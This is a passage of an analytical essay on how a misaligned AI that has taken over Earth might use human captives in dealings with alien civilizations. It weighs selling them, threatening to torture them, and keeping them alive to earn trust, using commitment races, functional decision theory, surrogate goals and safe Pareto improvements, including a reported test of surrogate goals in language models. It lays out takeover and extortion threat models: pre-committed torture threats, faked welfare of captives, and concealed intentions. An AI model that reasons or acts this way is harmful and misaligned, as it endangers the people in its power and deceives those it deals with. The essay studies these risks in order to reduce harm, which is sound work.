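In *Why we may expect our successors not to care about suffering*, Buhler argues that competition for space is especially likely to weed out concern about suffering. He compares two competing groups that both want happiness. The group with humane values also dislikes suffering, while the group he calls positive utilitarians doesn't mind how much suffering comes with that happiness.

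An agent's disvalue penalty is the amount of harm, by its own standards, that it would have to be responsible for to create as much value as it can. Suppose the humane group expects reckless expansion to cause $x$ units of suffering for every 10 units of value, and weighs a unit of each equally. Its penalty is then $x/10$. The positive utilitarians have a penalty of zero because they don't count suffering as a harm.

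Let $x$ be 3, and suppose that reckless expansion would create 100 units of value. The humane group subtracts 30 for the suffering and gets 70. If it could prevent all the suffering with precautions that reduced its territory by a tenth, it would get 90, so it would take them. The positive utilitarians compare 100 with 90 and expand recklessly, so they end up with more space.

The penalty also limits how much territory a humane group will sacrifice. In this example, it would refuse any precaution that reduced its territory by more than 30%. But if its penalty is above 1, reckless expansion looks worse to it than staying at home, and it might accept almost any loss of territory or never leave. Competition should therefore affect civilizations that put suffering first much more than those with many other aims.

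Almost anyone who dislikes something faces some penalty in the competition for space. Buhler gives the example of Bob, who likes buildings and dislikes trees. Bob might fill space with trees by mistake, or provoke an enemy into planting them. But suffering is harder to avoid than trees, because something like pain may be useful for controlling machines, and a small error in creating happy minds could produce miserable ones.

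### Could a civilization expand first and care later?

In 2012, Carl Shulman gave the best reply to this kind of argument. He imagined two neighbouring civilizations that start expanding at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts only want to spread as fast as possible. He argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they could expand at nearly full speed until they reached the most distant galaxies available, and only then start creating happy lives.

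At first, the Eudaimonians need only add an instruction to their probes to do this later. Anyone's probes would need an AI, star charts and a library of technology, which might take up exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Shulman guessed that the extra instruction would add about one part in a billion to that data. If the engines, fuel and other equipment weigh a thousand times as much as the data storage, the instruction slows the probe by about a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, or less than four days at light speed. Chance differences in the distances between stars would matter far more.

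The expansion of the universe limits how far the Locusts and the Eudaimonians can spread. Without that limit, even the Eudaimonians' tiny disadvantage would eventually let the Locusts surround them and take nearly everything. Shulman also expects probes to keep their goals intact, because computers can compare spare copies and correct errors far better than animals can when copying their genes.

One reader of Shulman's argument agreed with it but warned that waiting would take a lot of foresight and self-control. That seems like less of a problem for an AI than for a species whose members grow old and change their minds.

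Buhler finds much of this reasonable for civilizations that want to create something. He thinks preventing suffering is harder to postpone:

- The probes' own control systems or simulations might suffer during the expansion.
- A civilization has to prepare for conflict before it meets its rivals.
- It has more to lose if someone corrupts its goals, so it will spend more on guarding them.
- It may worry more about suffering it causes than about suffering it fails to prevent, which is a reason not to expand at all.

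The point about conflict is weaker than it looks, because a civilization can prepare on the way. In the earlier half-speed example, the two civilizations can see each other's frontiers 1.2 billion years before those frontiers meet. Suffering in the machinery is a more serious problem, but only if it has no good substitute. A commenter on *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* compared the most advanced technology to a mountain summit. If many routes lead to the top, a civilization can avoid those that involve suffering. If the only route requires suffering, civilizations that refuse to take it will lose to those that accept it.

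### What caution costs against other civilizations

Suppose civilizations start at random points at the same time, and the caring ones expand at a fraction $w$ of everyone else's speed. In any given time, they can reach only $w^3$ times as much volume. If a share $q$ of civilizations care, their share of space is

$$q' = \frac{q\,w^3}{q\,w^3 + 1 - q}.$$

| Speed of caring civilizations compared with others | Average territory compared with others | Share of space if 20% care | Share of space if 5% care |
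|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 20% | 5.0% |
| 99% | 97% | 19.5% | 4.9% |
| 90% | 73% | 15% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 3% | 0.7% |

A caring civilization would have to be much slower before this made much difference, and it would lose little ground by thinking carefully before leaving home. In *Space races*, Anders Sandberg (2018) calculates that on a journey of a billion light years near light speed, a one-year delay matters about as much as a speed difference of one part in a billion. A civilization that took a million years to work out how to expand without causing suffering would therefore lose about as much as if it were 0.1% slower (the first row of the table).

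Speeds may also be very similar because everyone runs into the same physical limits. If a civilization makes a fraction $f$ of its available mass into probes and converts the rest perfectly into energy to launch them, their speed is

$$v = c\sqrt{1-f^2}.$$

Launching half the mass gives 87% of light speed, and launching a tenth gives 99.5%. Launching less than that adds little speed, and collisions with dust and gas become a problem. By Sandberg's figures, a cube one metre across would get hot enough to melt iron at about 99.7% of light speed, while a thin rod could reach about 99.995%. A civilization using cubes would end up with only about 1% less territory than one using rods.

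Sandberg finds that the energy needed to reach these speed limits is a very small share of the resources that a civilization could go on to claim. A civilization that wants those resources for good purposes therefore has the same reason to spend energy on speed as one that wants them for paperclips.

Selection between civilizations is weaker still for an AI looking for buyers, because a slow civilization can still be its neighbour. Even a slow civilization completely surrounded by faster ones would border at least one of them, and the AI could still meet it, though it would have less to offer. The AI would be much less likely to meet civilizations that never leave home, and they would have very little to offer.

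### Racing within a civilization

A million-year delay makes little difference against a rival a billion light years away, but it would be disastrous against a rival on the same planet. If several groups leave the same home system, the most cautious group may find that the others have already claimed everything.

Hanson (1998) models such a race in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. Colonists land at an "oasis", such as a star, build up resources, and launch seeds towards other oases. Nobody can enforce ownership of an empty oasis, so the first to arrive keeps it. Hanson also assumes that colonists have different values, that each colony makes its own decisions, and that the race lasts for many generations.

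Let $x$ be the distance between one generation's oasis and the next, and $T$ the time from one landing to the next. If a colony launches $N$ seeds, and it takes $A$ launches for one to survive on average, the leading colonists follow the strategy that solves

$$\max \frac{x}{T} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{N}{A} \ge 1.$$

At the front, only one seed from each colony survives on average. If a colony launches 1,000 seeds and ten survive, a rival could pull ahead by launching its seeds sooner or faster, even if only one of them survived. This competition continues until no colony has surplus survivors left to trade for speed.

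In such a race, using resources for anything else puts a colony at a disadvantage. If caring colonies at the front use a tenth of their resources for something else and so launch a tenth fewer seeds, every ten colonies leave nine successors. After 100 generations, their numbers have fallen to about 1/38,000 of the original. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

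The share of caring colonies that remain depends heavily on the number of generations. With the same loss per generation, 7% would remain after 25 generations and 73% after three. Reaching a neighbour 1.5 billion light years away takes at least 25 generations if no hop is longer than 60 million light years, as in Olson's simulated routes. Sandberg thinks intergalactic settlement could involve few generations because probes could travel very far between stops. At half the speed of light, a civilization that stops once every billion years gets almost as far as one that stops constantly. With so few generations, Hanson's race would have little opportunity to change anyone's values.

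In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a less technical version of the model, Hanson (2008) gives at least a 5% chance that the model's assumptions fit at least 5% of our descendants. He also explains that a civilization could avoid the race if a strong government kept all its colonists' values similar and so controlled how they expanded. The government would have to act before the colonists left, because once enough colonists with different aims were travelling away fast enough, nobody behind could reward or punish them.

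He adds that colonists who settle behind the front face only weak selection. A colony loses little ground in the race by leaving a few people behind, so the values of those people could be almost anything. Since most of a civilization's territory lies behind the front, most of its people might care about suffering even if the colonists at the front didn't. That would help the AI only a little, because it meets the people at the front first. It might still find buyers farther back, but their answers could take billions of years to arrive.

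### When do values stop changing?

Buhler thinks the importance of this race depends mainly on whether a civilization fixes its values before expansion can favour some of its members over others. If it does, only selection between civilizations remains, which he expects to matter far less than selection within them.

A commenter on the same essay thought both effects were weak, because selection requires many different agents competing for a long time, and the people trying to control advanced AI seem only somewhat keener on expansion than average. Buhler replied that an AI might stay under the control of several groups and help each pursue its own aims. Groups that wanted to expand safely would then lose to those that wanted only to expand. If the safety-minded groups joined the faster ones to make them more careful, the faster ones would gradually push them out for slowing the project down.

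This could happen in a civilization where rivals share control of its AI. It's less likely where a single AI has taken over, whether or not its makers intended its goals, because that AI can send out exact copies of itself. Another reader of Buhler's essays pointed out that without such changes in values, the descendants of the first colonists can't be more expansionist than the most expansionist of those colonists. I expect many of the civilizations at the boundary to have stable values, because most of them probably have AI that can preserve its goals.

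The remaining selection happens before departure. Riché's *The Convergent Path to the Stars* describes races that leave most of the influence with a small group, in Earth's case perhaps 10 to 10,000 people, and winning these races does not require concern for the weak.

Some of the dangers Riché lists, though, would weed out less caring civilizations. War is more likely to destroy societies that are uncooperative or have little empathy for its victims, and environmental damage is more likely to stop those that care little about future generations. He thinks these filters are probably much weaker than the races. They also favour care for one's own species more clearly than care for captives from another, but they are a reason not to assume that every stage makes civilizations more callous.

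### Could caring be an advantage?

Several readers of *Why we may expect our successors not to care about suffering* doubted that concern about suffering would be only a burden. One noted that religious people put much effort into things other than survival, yet often have more children. Buhler answered that people in rich countries live in an unusual period when they can believe almost anything and still do well. He added that religions would probably have spread less successfully if their followers had worried more about the suffering of the people they were converting.

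Another reader cited the physicist David Deutsch, who argues that lasting progress requires tolerance, respect for truth and openness to criticism. A society that keeps correcting its scientific mistakes should correct its moral ones too. These traits might help a civilization reach the stars, but the argument gives less reason to expect kindness at the frontier of its expansion. Hanson and Sandberg both assume that technology eventually stops improving much. After that, a civilization can keep expanding with what it already knows.

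A stranger suggestion was that civilizations horrified by suffering might destroy the universe around them, perhaps by triggering vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a lower-energy state that would spread at nearly the speed of light. Nobody could outrun it, so these civilizations would in a sense win the competition for space, but they would be useless to an AI as trading partners.

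A commenter also objected that strong selection rarely makes everything alike, since evolution has produced an enormous variety of species and cultures. Another replied that a single trait can still be predictable. You couldn't guess from a photograph of a rainforest which animals live there, but you could fairly safely guess that they are mostly selfish. This is a good answer to the general objection, but it doesn't show how much of a competitive disadvantage a small amount of concern would be.

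### How much lower should the estimate be?

The answer depends mainly on whether civilizations usually fix their values before they spread. Suppose there is a 70% chance that they do, and that competition then reduces the share of civilizations with such concern by only a twentieth. In the other 30% of cases, long races at the frontier remove nine tenths of the civilizations that have it. These figures are guesses meant to indicate the likely size of the effect.

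| Share that care before selection | Average share after selection | Chance that at least one of 15 neighbours cares, before selection | The same chance after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14% | 96% | 75% |
| 3% | 2.1% | 37% | 26% |

The last column treats the 70% and 30% cases separately, because the same answer probably applies to all the neighbours. Reducing $q$ by about a third seems reasonable for civilizations that care moderately about weaker beings. For those that put preventing suffering above everything else, a tenfold reduction wouldn't be surprising, because many of them would hesitate to expand at all.

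Competition for space should hardly select against the very small amounts of kindness Christiano has in mind. A civilization willing to spend a millionth of its resources on weaker beings loses almost no territory even if it spends them during the race, and it can wait until the race is over. Competition therefore doesn't weaken the case for selling captives much.

Competition's effect on extortion is less clear. In a comment on Buhler's essay, Riché pointed out that if competition leaves civilizations that care about suffering with fewer resources, conflicts with them should also cause less suffering. Buhler agreed that this seems right if the survivors are indifferent to suffering, but was unsure what would happen if they still cared a little.

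Some civilizations could care a great deal about suffering and still expand as fast as those that don't. They might have found a way to expand without causing suffering, or put off acting on their concern until they had claimed their territory. Others might give little thought to the suffering their expansion causes, yet be appalled when a neighbour tortures someone in front of them. Any of these civilizations could reach the boundary with as much territory as an indifferent rival, so an AI would have something to gain by threatening to make its captives suffer.

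## Would a civilization that cares give in to a threat?

Suppose an AI from Earth meets a civilization that would hate to see its captives suffer. The AI demands 10 galaxies near the boundary, and threatens to run the captives in agony if the counterparty refuses. The counterparty would give up as many as 30 galaxies to prevent that. Carrying out the threat would use resources worth 1 galaxy to the AI. Measured in galaxies, the possible results are:

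| What happens | AI | Counterparty |
|---|---|---|
| The AI makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| The AI makes a threat and the counterparty pays | +10 | −10 |
| The counterparty refuses and the AI backs down | 0 | 0 |
| The counterparty refuses and the AI tortures the captives | −1 | −30 |

Once the counterparty has refused, the AI would gain nothing from torture and would lose a galaxy by carrying it out, so it would do better to back down. A counterparty that knows this can safely refuse. The AI therefore has to commit in advance to carrying out the threat, and the counterparty has to believe that commitment.

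Let $x$ be the demand, $h$ the harm to the counterparty and $c$ the cost to the AI of carrying out the threat. If the counterparty thinks the AI will go through with it with probability $b$, refusing costs $bh$ on average and paying costs $x$. Paying is better when

$$b > \frac{x}{h},$$

which is one third in this example.

The AI has to commit before it knows the answer. If it expects the counterparty to pay with probability $p$, the commitment gains it $px - (1-p)c$ on average. That is worthwhile when

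$$p > \frac{c}{x+c},$$

or one in eleven with these numbers. So if the AI is at least 91% sure that the counterparty will refuse, it has no reason to make the threat. A known policy of never paying would turn the threat into a certain loss.

That protection depends heavily on how many resources the torture would take. If it takes a hundredth of a galaxy, a 1 in 1,000 chance that the other civilization gives in is enough to make the threat worthwhile. A hundredth of a galaxy is about a billion stars, and simulating every human now alive in agony would probably take much less than the energy output of one star. To deter the threat, the other civilization would have to convince the AI that it would almost certainly refuse.

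### Refusing as a policy

A civilization may intend never to give in and then change its mind when a believable threat arrives, because by then its only options are to lose 10 galaxies by giving in or 30 by refusing. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) that a rational agent would refuse even then. Under their theory, an agent considers what would happen if its whole decision procedure gave a different answer, including the effect on anyone who had predicted that answer.

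They illustrate this with a blackmailer who has a secret that would cost both her and her victim $1,000,000 if it came out. She can start a program that will publish the secret unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it starts, so she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Causal and evidential reasoners both pay, since the program is already running and $1,000 is much less than $1,000,000, and this makes them good targets. An agent following functional decision theory reasons that if it were the kind of agent that refuses, the blackmailer would have predicted this and not started the program. Because it would refuse even after receiving the demand, she doesn't blackmail it.

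Under the theory, whether to refuse depends on how often refusers are threatened anyway. If the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09% of the time, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average, which is less than paying, so the agent refuses. If she makes that mistake more than 0.1% of the time, refusing costs more and the agent pays. In the captives example, refusing is the better policy as long as fewer than a third of refusers face the threat anyway.

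This reduces what the AI could extract but doesn't eliminate it. If 1% of refusers suffer the threat by mistake, a counterparty with a policy of refusing loses the equivalent of 0.3 galaxies on average, so it would agree to any demand smaller than that. Captives would be worth about a hundredth as much as if the counterparty always gave in.

Even an agent that gives in to threats has reason to change before anyone threatens it. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, note that if someone were about to steal its source code, such an agent would pay for the chance to commit to refusing blackmail. An expanding civilization has a similar reason to commit before any neighbour can study it.

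*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) suggests that an AI could do this by publicly changing its goals so that it would hate giving in. A captor could use the same method to make its threats believable. But blackmail is hard to define, and an AI that refused all blackmail might still want to bribe some of its enemies into an alliance. A buyer that is willing to pay for captives but not to give in to extortion has a similar problem. It has to know whether the AI would have erased its records anyway, and if it gets this wrong, it could turn down a fair sale or reward a threat.

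### Who commits first?

In the blackmail example, the victim's policy is already settled and the blackmailer responds to it. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers what happens when each side wants to commit first and make the other respond. If an AI has committed to threatening every neighbour, whatever the neighbour's policy, refusing no longer prevents the threat. A neighbour that learns of this commitment before settling its own policy does better to give in.

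Kokotajlo compares this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins. He calls agents that care only about the consequences of their actions "bullies", because they threaten anyone likely to give in, and "cowards", because they give in to threats they believe. When two such agents meet, each wants to commit before it learns what the other has done. If both do, they may both throw out their steering wheels.

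Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that think briefly about game theory and then bind themselves to resist and punish bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are standard formulas for a fair division, but they often give slightly different answers. Years later the AIs meet, each sees the other as a bully, and they fight an all-out war. He says he isn't certain this is a big problem, but he thinks it might be.

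The same thing can happen in the captives example even if neither side is foolish. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 20% chance that the counterparty will pay. Committing to the threat gains it 1.2 galaxies on average, so it commits. The counterparty thinks only 10% of captors would threaten a known refuser. It therefore expects to lose 3 galaxies' worth of value on average by refusing and 10 by paying, so it binds itself to refuse. When they meet, the AI tortures the captives, and both sides end up worse off than if they had never met.

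*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows that agents can fail to reach a deal they would both prefer to no deal, even when they can read each other's source code. In its example, two AI assistants have to agree on a time for a meeting. Their owners prefer different times, but both would rather meet at an inconvenient time than not at all. Each assistant submits a program that can respond to the other's code. If each assistant expects the other's program to yield to a firm demand, both submit programs that always insist on their own owner's preferred time, and the meeting doesn't happen. Being able to read the code doesn't help, because neither program changes its demand in response to what it reads.

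Yudkowsky doubts that rational agents would get caught like this. If someone demands $6 of a $10 prize and he thinks $5 is fair, he would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other side then averages slightly less than $5, so it gains nothing by demanding more than $5. He still gets $4 most of the time, which avoids most of the cost of disagreeing about fairness.

This strategy works much less well for captives. Someone whose $6 demand is rejected loses $6, but the AI loses only 1 galaxy if its threat is refused. To remove the AI's incentive to make threats, the counterparty could give in at most about one time in eleven. If torture used up only a hundredth of a galaxy, it could give in only about one time in 1,000, which is almost the same as never giving in.

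Another proposal, in *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), was that a superintelligence could avoid a rival's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the rival. The author found a potentially fatal flaw within days. The remaining claim is that the method might keep a small clash between commitments from turning into a disaster.

Yudkowsky and Soares have the better argument if the captor knows the other civilization's policy before it commits, since threatening a civilization that is sure to refuse is a waste. Kokotajlo's objection applies if the captor has to guess, which is mostly the case between civilizations that have never met.

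### Making a failed threat harmless

Besides refusing or giving in, a civilization might be able to change what the AI threatens, so that nobody suffers if the threat fails. This is the idea behind surrogate goals. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named them in a blog post the next year.

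*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) describes a businessman, Bob, whose AI agent bargains for him. A rival, Alice, threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob unless he leaves the market. Bob could make his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 as about the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses, she burns $100 and Bob loses nothing.

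A counterparty could similarly build a bargaining agent that minds the AI wasting a galaxy's worth of energy as much as it minds the AI torturing humans. The AI would lose nothing by threatening to waste energy instead, because it would be as likely as before to get its 10 galaxies. If the agent refused, the AI would waste the energy and leave the captives alone.

For this to work, the AI must believe that the agent really cares about the wasted energy. If it suspects the agent will ignore the harmless threat, it will go back to the harmful one. Carrying out the substitute must also take the AI no more resources than torture. If both take the same resources, the AI has no reason to prefer either, so Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent somewhat less likely to give in to the original threat. That would harm the counterparty if the AI failed to notice the surrogate goal.

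A surrogate goal could also invite threats from civilizations with no captives, since anyone can waste energy. To avoid this, the threatened civilization would have to care about wasted energy only when the captor could have threatened to harm captives instead. If the AI needs captives for its threat to count, it still has a reason to keep them, though less reason to harm them.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can follow a surrogate goal in 101 invented scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally severe surrogate threat to burn money. Simply telling a model to adopt the goal worked poorly. Extra training made a model's responses to both kinds of threat nearly the same. So did having the model detect the surrogate threat, rewrite it as an ordinary threat, and respond to the rewritten version in a fresh conversation. This rewriting method also had the fewest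 side effects. The models were old ones, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, so newer ones may well do better. The tests show that an AI can be made to respond in the right way, but they didn't include a threatener that had to decide whether to switch to the surrogate threat.

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a term Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off and can make some better off, however they would otherwise have bargained. The parties don't have to agree on what is fair or who would have won.

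*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on the game of Chicken. The players commit to act on the result of a token version of the game, then play that version, in which they only write down their moves.

| Moves | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 each | −2 each |
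| One dares, the other swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Both swerve | 3 each | 4 each |

Each token payoff is half the original plus 2.5, so the players have no reason to play differently than in the original game. But no outcome is worse for either of them, and most are better. If both dare in the token game, a lottery makes them crash for real only 5 times in 12. A captor and a counterparty might likewise agree that if a demand is refused, the AI will carry out its threat only some of the time. Both would have to agree to this before either made a demand, and each would have to trust that the other was bound by the lottery's result.

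DiGiovanni and colleagues replace the joint agreement with programs that renegotiate. Each program works out what would happen if both sides followed their original plans. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs accept the same improvement, they switch to the improvement. Otherwise they follow the original plans. Under fairly mild assumptions about what the players believe, each should be willing to renegotiate at least up to the lowest payoff it could get in any outcome without waste. In the captives example, the AI would then have no reason to torture anyone. It would get at least 0 instead of −1, and the counterparty would lose at most 10 galaxies instead of 30.

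This result assumes that the players can read each other's programs precisely and that both take part. Two civilizations could exchange code by radio, but neither could be sure that the other was running the code it had sent. They might solve this by jointly building a machine at the boundary that each side can inspect, though by then one of them may have made a commitment that rules out renegotiation. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni worries about AIs locking in such commitments. The AI could guard against this without knowing anything about its neighbours, by including a clause in its original instructions that allows a harmless substitute whenever that would serve it equally well.

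### Threats between strangers

Alien civilizations have an unusually long time to make commitments before they learn about each other. In the earlier half-speed example, the first light to reach each frontier from the other side left that side's home when its expansion began. An AI that wanted its neighbours to learn of its commitments as early as possible would have to broadcast them as it left Earth, when it knew least about who might be listening.

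A head start would help it be heard first. If one side in that example had set out a billion years before the other, its first broadcast would reach the other's frontier nearly 400 million years before it received anything in return. But long before that broadcast arrived, the later side could have committed to refusing threats. Since neither side can influence the other until a signal arrives, both might do better to spend the time thinking and let their commitments depend on what they learn.

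They could also learn from third parties. In his essay *Non-Grabby Legacies*, Hanson suggests that two expanding civilizations may have received messages from the same dozens of civilizations that never expanded. Those messages could give both sides similar expectations about how to divide territory, or help each predict what the other will do. This would help only if enough of these non-expanding civilizations exist and they send messages.

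If the AI and its counterparty deal with each other only once, neither has to worry about how its behaviour affects later bargains between them. But if they share a boundary, they may be neighbours for billions of years, and the AI can keep copies of the captives and repeat its demand after the counterparty gives in. After giving up 10 galaxies three times, the counterparty has lost as much as if it had let the AI carry out the threat at the start. If it expects more demands to follow, it should refuse the first. The AI might therefore have to bind itself never to repeat the demand in order to get anything.

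The counterparty also has to decide whether the captives exist. A recording of someone in pain could be fake, and a brain record could describe a person who never lived. If the counterparty objects to all suffering, it matters less whether the captives are real humans, but the AI could still fake the torture to save resources. If these doubts bring the counterparty's estimate of $b$ below one third, it will refuse. The AI could address the doubts by letting inspectors examine the captives at the boundary, but the inspectors might find a way to rescue them.

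Over time, civilizations that pay would have less territory than those that refuse. A civilization with 100 galaxies that paid 10 to each of three neighbours would keep 70, and the payments would make those neighbours stronger if they later fought. But if the AI is the first other civilization its neighbour has met, no other civilization has extorted the neighbour before, so these losses can't yet have weeded it out if it is inclined to pay. It may still have learned to refuse from conflicts at home, or worked out the reasons in advance.

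### War as the alternative

The two sides may be about equally strong, since both have probably reached the limits of technology. In *An Alien War Nightmare*, Hanson (2022) suggests that long-range weapons would be of little use in such a war against targets that keep moving unpredictably, so the side with more military resources near the fighting would usually win. Moving large amounts of equipment at more than about 2% of the speed of light might take enormous resources, unlike sending self-copying probes.

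Hanson fears that one civilization might tax its interior to build an overwhelming force at the border. If attackers aren't at too great a disadvantage, it might then take territory just by threatening to attack. Even at 2% of the speed of light, it could advance through a neighbour's whole territory before the expansion of space separates groups of galaxies. Civilizations that feared this would have to start preparing before they knew anything about their neighbours. If both sides prepared equally well, they would have wasted much of what they own.

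If the AI could win a war against the alien civilization, it wouldn't need captives to take territory. Captives are more useful when the two sides are evenly matched and defence is easier than attack. In that case, the AI can't take 10 galaxies by force, but it might get them by threatening to harm the captives, which the other side's defences can't prevent.

The counterparty can respond with a threat of its own. Suppose it binds itself to attack anyone who tortures captives, and each side would lose 8 galaxies in the war. The AI would then lose 9 galaxies instead of 1 by carrying out its original threat, so it should make that threat only if it expects the counterparty to give in at least 47% of the time. This is much better protection than refusal alone. But if the AI has already committed, the captives suffer anyway and the war follows, leaving the counterparty 38 galaxies worse off.

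Other neighbours could strengthen this deterrent. Hanson points out that where three civilizations meet, two can ally against the third even if all three are equally strong. He thinks this would encourage civilizations to seem similar, so that others would choose them as allies. A captor known for torture might have more trouble finding allies, though an AI with no interest in suffering might not mind the torture.

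### When would the AI carry out a threat?

The AI gets what it wants if the counterparty gives in, but it has no reason to make a threat if it knows the counterparty will refuse. The captives suffer when the AI has committed to a threat in the hope that the counterparty will give in, and the counterparty turns out to have committed to refusing. This happens most often when nearly all civilizations refuse.

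Suppose the AI can't tell which neighbours would give in, but correctly estimates what share of them would. If it demands 10 galaxies, it should threaten every neighbour when that share is higher than the figure in the second column. The third column gives the share of threats it would have to carry out if the share giving in were just above that figure.

| Cost to the AI of carrying out a threat | Share of payers that makes threats worthwhile | Share of threats it carries out |
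|---|---|---|
| 9 galaxies, including a war | 47% | 53% |
| 1 galaxy | 9% | 91% |
| 0.1 galaxies | 1% | 99% |
| 0.01 galaxies | 0.1% | 99.9% |

If torture uses a tenth of a galaxy's resources and 2% of civilizations that care would give in, the AI would gain by threatening them all, and would carry out 98% of its threats. If that 2% also refused, it would threaten nobody. So even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about almost every advanced civilization, the few that give in could cause great harm to captives. A civilization that gives in protects the captives in its own case, but gives the AI more reason to threaten others.

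Anything that helps the AI tell which civilizations would give in to a threat would reduce the harm, because it could then leave the others alone. Civilizations that intend to refuse therefore have a strong reason to prove it before the AI commits, while those that might give in have a reason to pretend they would refuse. If the AI can't trust what any of them tell it, it has to go back to estimating how likely they are to give in on average.

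An audience gives the AI another reason to carry out a threat. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that carrying out a threat makes later ones more believable, and that a victim who gives in encourages others to make threats. The author expects a reputation for carrying out threats to hurt the threatener more often than it helps, but is far from sure. Among aliens, the effect would be slow, since news of what the AI did might take hundreds of millions of years to reach the next civilization.

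The AI could also carry out a threat that it would no longer choose to make. The system at the frontier can't consult Earth in time. If its instructions require it to punish every refusal, it will torture the captives even if the original AI has since learned that nobody gives in.

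## Would threats, sales or good treatment serve the AI best?

Besides threatening captives or selling them, the AI could treat them well and present this as evidence that it can live alongside weaker beings, so that other civilizations might trust it more. Threats, sales and good treatment each require something different from the other civilization.

| Use | What the counterparty must be like | What the AI must prove | Most useful form of captive |
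|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | It hates the harm and might give in | It will do the harm if the counterparty refuses | Running copies, which it can hurt in any number |
| Sale | It wants the captives and will pay | They are real and undamaged, and it has kept no copies | Stored records |
| Good treatment | It deals more generously with AIs that spared their makers | Its makers are alive and have been well | Living people whom others can visit |

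When it takes over, the AI doesn't have to choose between a threat and a sale, because it can do either with a stored record billions of years later. But if it wants to show that its makers have lived well for a billion years, it has to start treating them well straight away.

### Would the AI rather sell or threaten?

In the earlier example, an AI that demands 10 galaxies, and would use up a tenth of a galaxy on torture, gains by making threats if more than about 1% of the civilizations it threatens give in. Suppose it could instead offer the captives for sale, and half of those civilizations would pay 1 galaxy for them. The offer brings in half a galaxy on average. A threat does better only if

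$$10p - 0.1(1-p) > 0.5,$$

where $p$ is the share that would give in, so $p$ has to be above about 6%. The chance of a sale therefore protects the captives somewhat.

That protection disappears if the AI can then threaten anyone who declines to buy. The offer then becomes a threat, and a civilization that never gives in to threats might turn it down. So an AI that wants a good price has a reason to bind itself never to harm its captives.

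Copies also make a sale harder. A buyer who wants to rescue people gains much less if the AI keeps copies, because it could sell those again or torture them later. Nobody at the boundary could check that it had deleted every copy in its territory. A collector who only wants some humans to look at wouldn't mind if the AI kept copies.

### Could good treatment win trust?

Two civilizations that meet could both gain by dividing territory peacefully or joining forces against a third, provided each expects the other to keep its word. Under a proposed policy called "preserve progenitors", a misaligned AI might keep its makers alive partly to earn that trust. Other civilizations might take an AI that had wiped out its makers for a ruthless maximizer, and refuse to deal with it or even attack it. Civilizations whose AI still serves its makers might be especially hostile. The AI wouldn't know its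 neighbours' norms in advance, and it couldn't undo an extinction, so sparing humans would be a hedge.

How much this matters to the AI depends on its decision theory. A causal reasoner would spare humans only if it expected this to cause something it wants, such as better terms from a neighbour, and would have no reason to continue once they stopped being useful. An evidential reasoner might spare them because doing so would be a sign that agents like itself fare well. But it could also decide that ruthless agents are the ones that survive, and then killing its makers would be the good sign. An AI that follows functional decision theory would take into account that similar AIs elsewhere will treat their makers the same way. The proposal's author thinks the argument is strongest for this last kind of AI and weakest for the causal reasoner.

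That ranking is doubtful. An AI that wants paperclips gains nothing when a distant AI spares its own makers, unless the reasoning that leads the distant AI to spare them also makes it a better neighbour. The causal argument is simpler. The counterparty will meet the AI, see whether the AI's makers are alive, and may act differently as a result.

Good treatment of humans may be only weak evidence that an AI is trustworthy. If keeping humans takes a trivial share of its resources, an AI that plans to cheat alien civilizations can do it too. Suppose half of all AIs are trustworthy, and that 90% of the trustworthy ones and 60% of the others keep their makers alive. Finding an AI's makers alive then raises the chance that it is trustworthy from 50% to 60%, while finding them dead lowers it to 20%. With these numbers, sparing its makers does more to help an AI avoid suspicion than to earn it trust.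 The AI could earn more trust by being far more generous than it needs to be.

The AI might also fake its captives' welfare. It could alter people so that they always seem happy, or kill them and fabricate evidence that they are well. If faking is easier than keeping people well, other civilizations will ignore such evidence, and the AI will have no reason to provide it. The proposal's author admits having no strong answer to this, and says only that an AI whose makers really were well would have reason to welcome observers. Light from Earth might help a little, because the AI can't alter it after it has left. In the half-speed example, the light that reaches the boundary when the frontiers meet will leave Earth about 1.6 billion years from now. With an enormous telescope, the other civilization could perhaps check whether Earth still had a breathable atmosphere at that time, but not whether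 people there were happy.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs could do without such signals. They might inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves to be easy to read, or jointly build a third AI that both trust. If the counterparty can read the AI's intentions directly, keeping humans alive adds no evidence. The proposal's author replies that opening its mind to a stranger is dangerous for an AI, because the stranger might find weaknesses in it and, if more advanced, could present a false mind in return. These risks justify caution at first, but neighbours who see each other a billion years before they meet have plenty of time to agree on a safe procedure.

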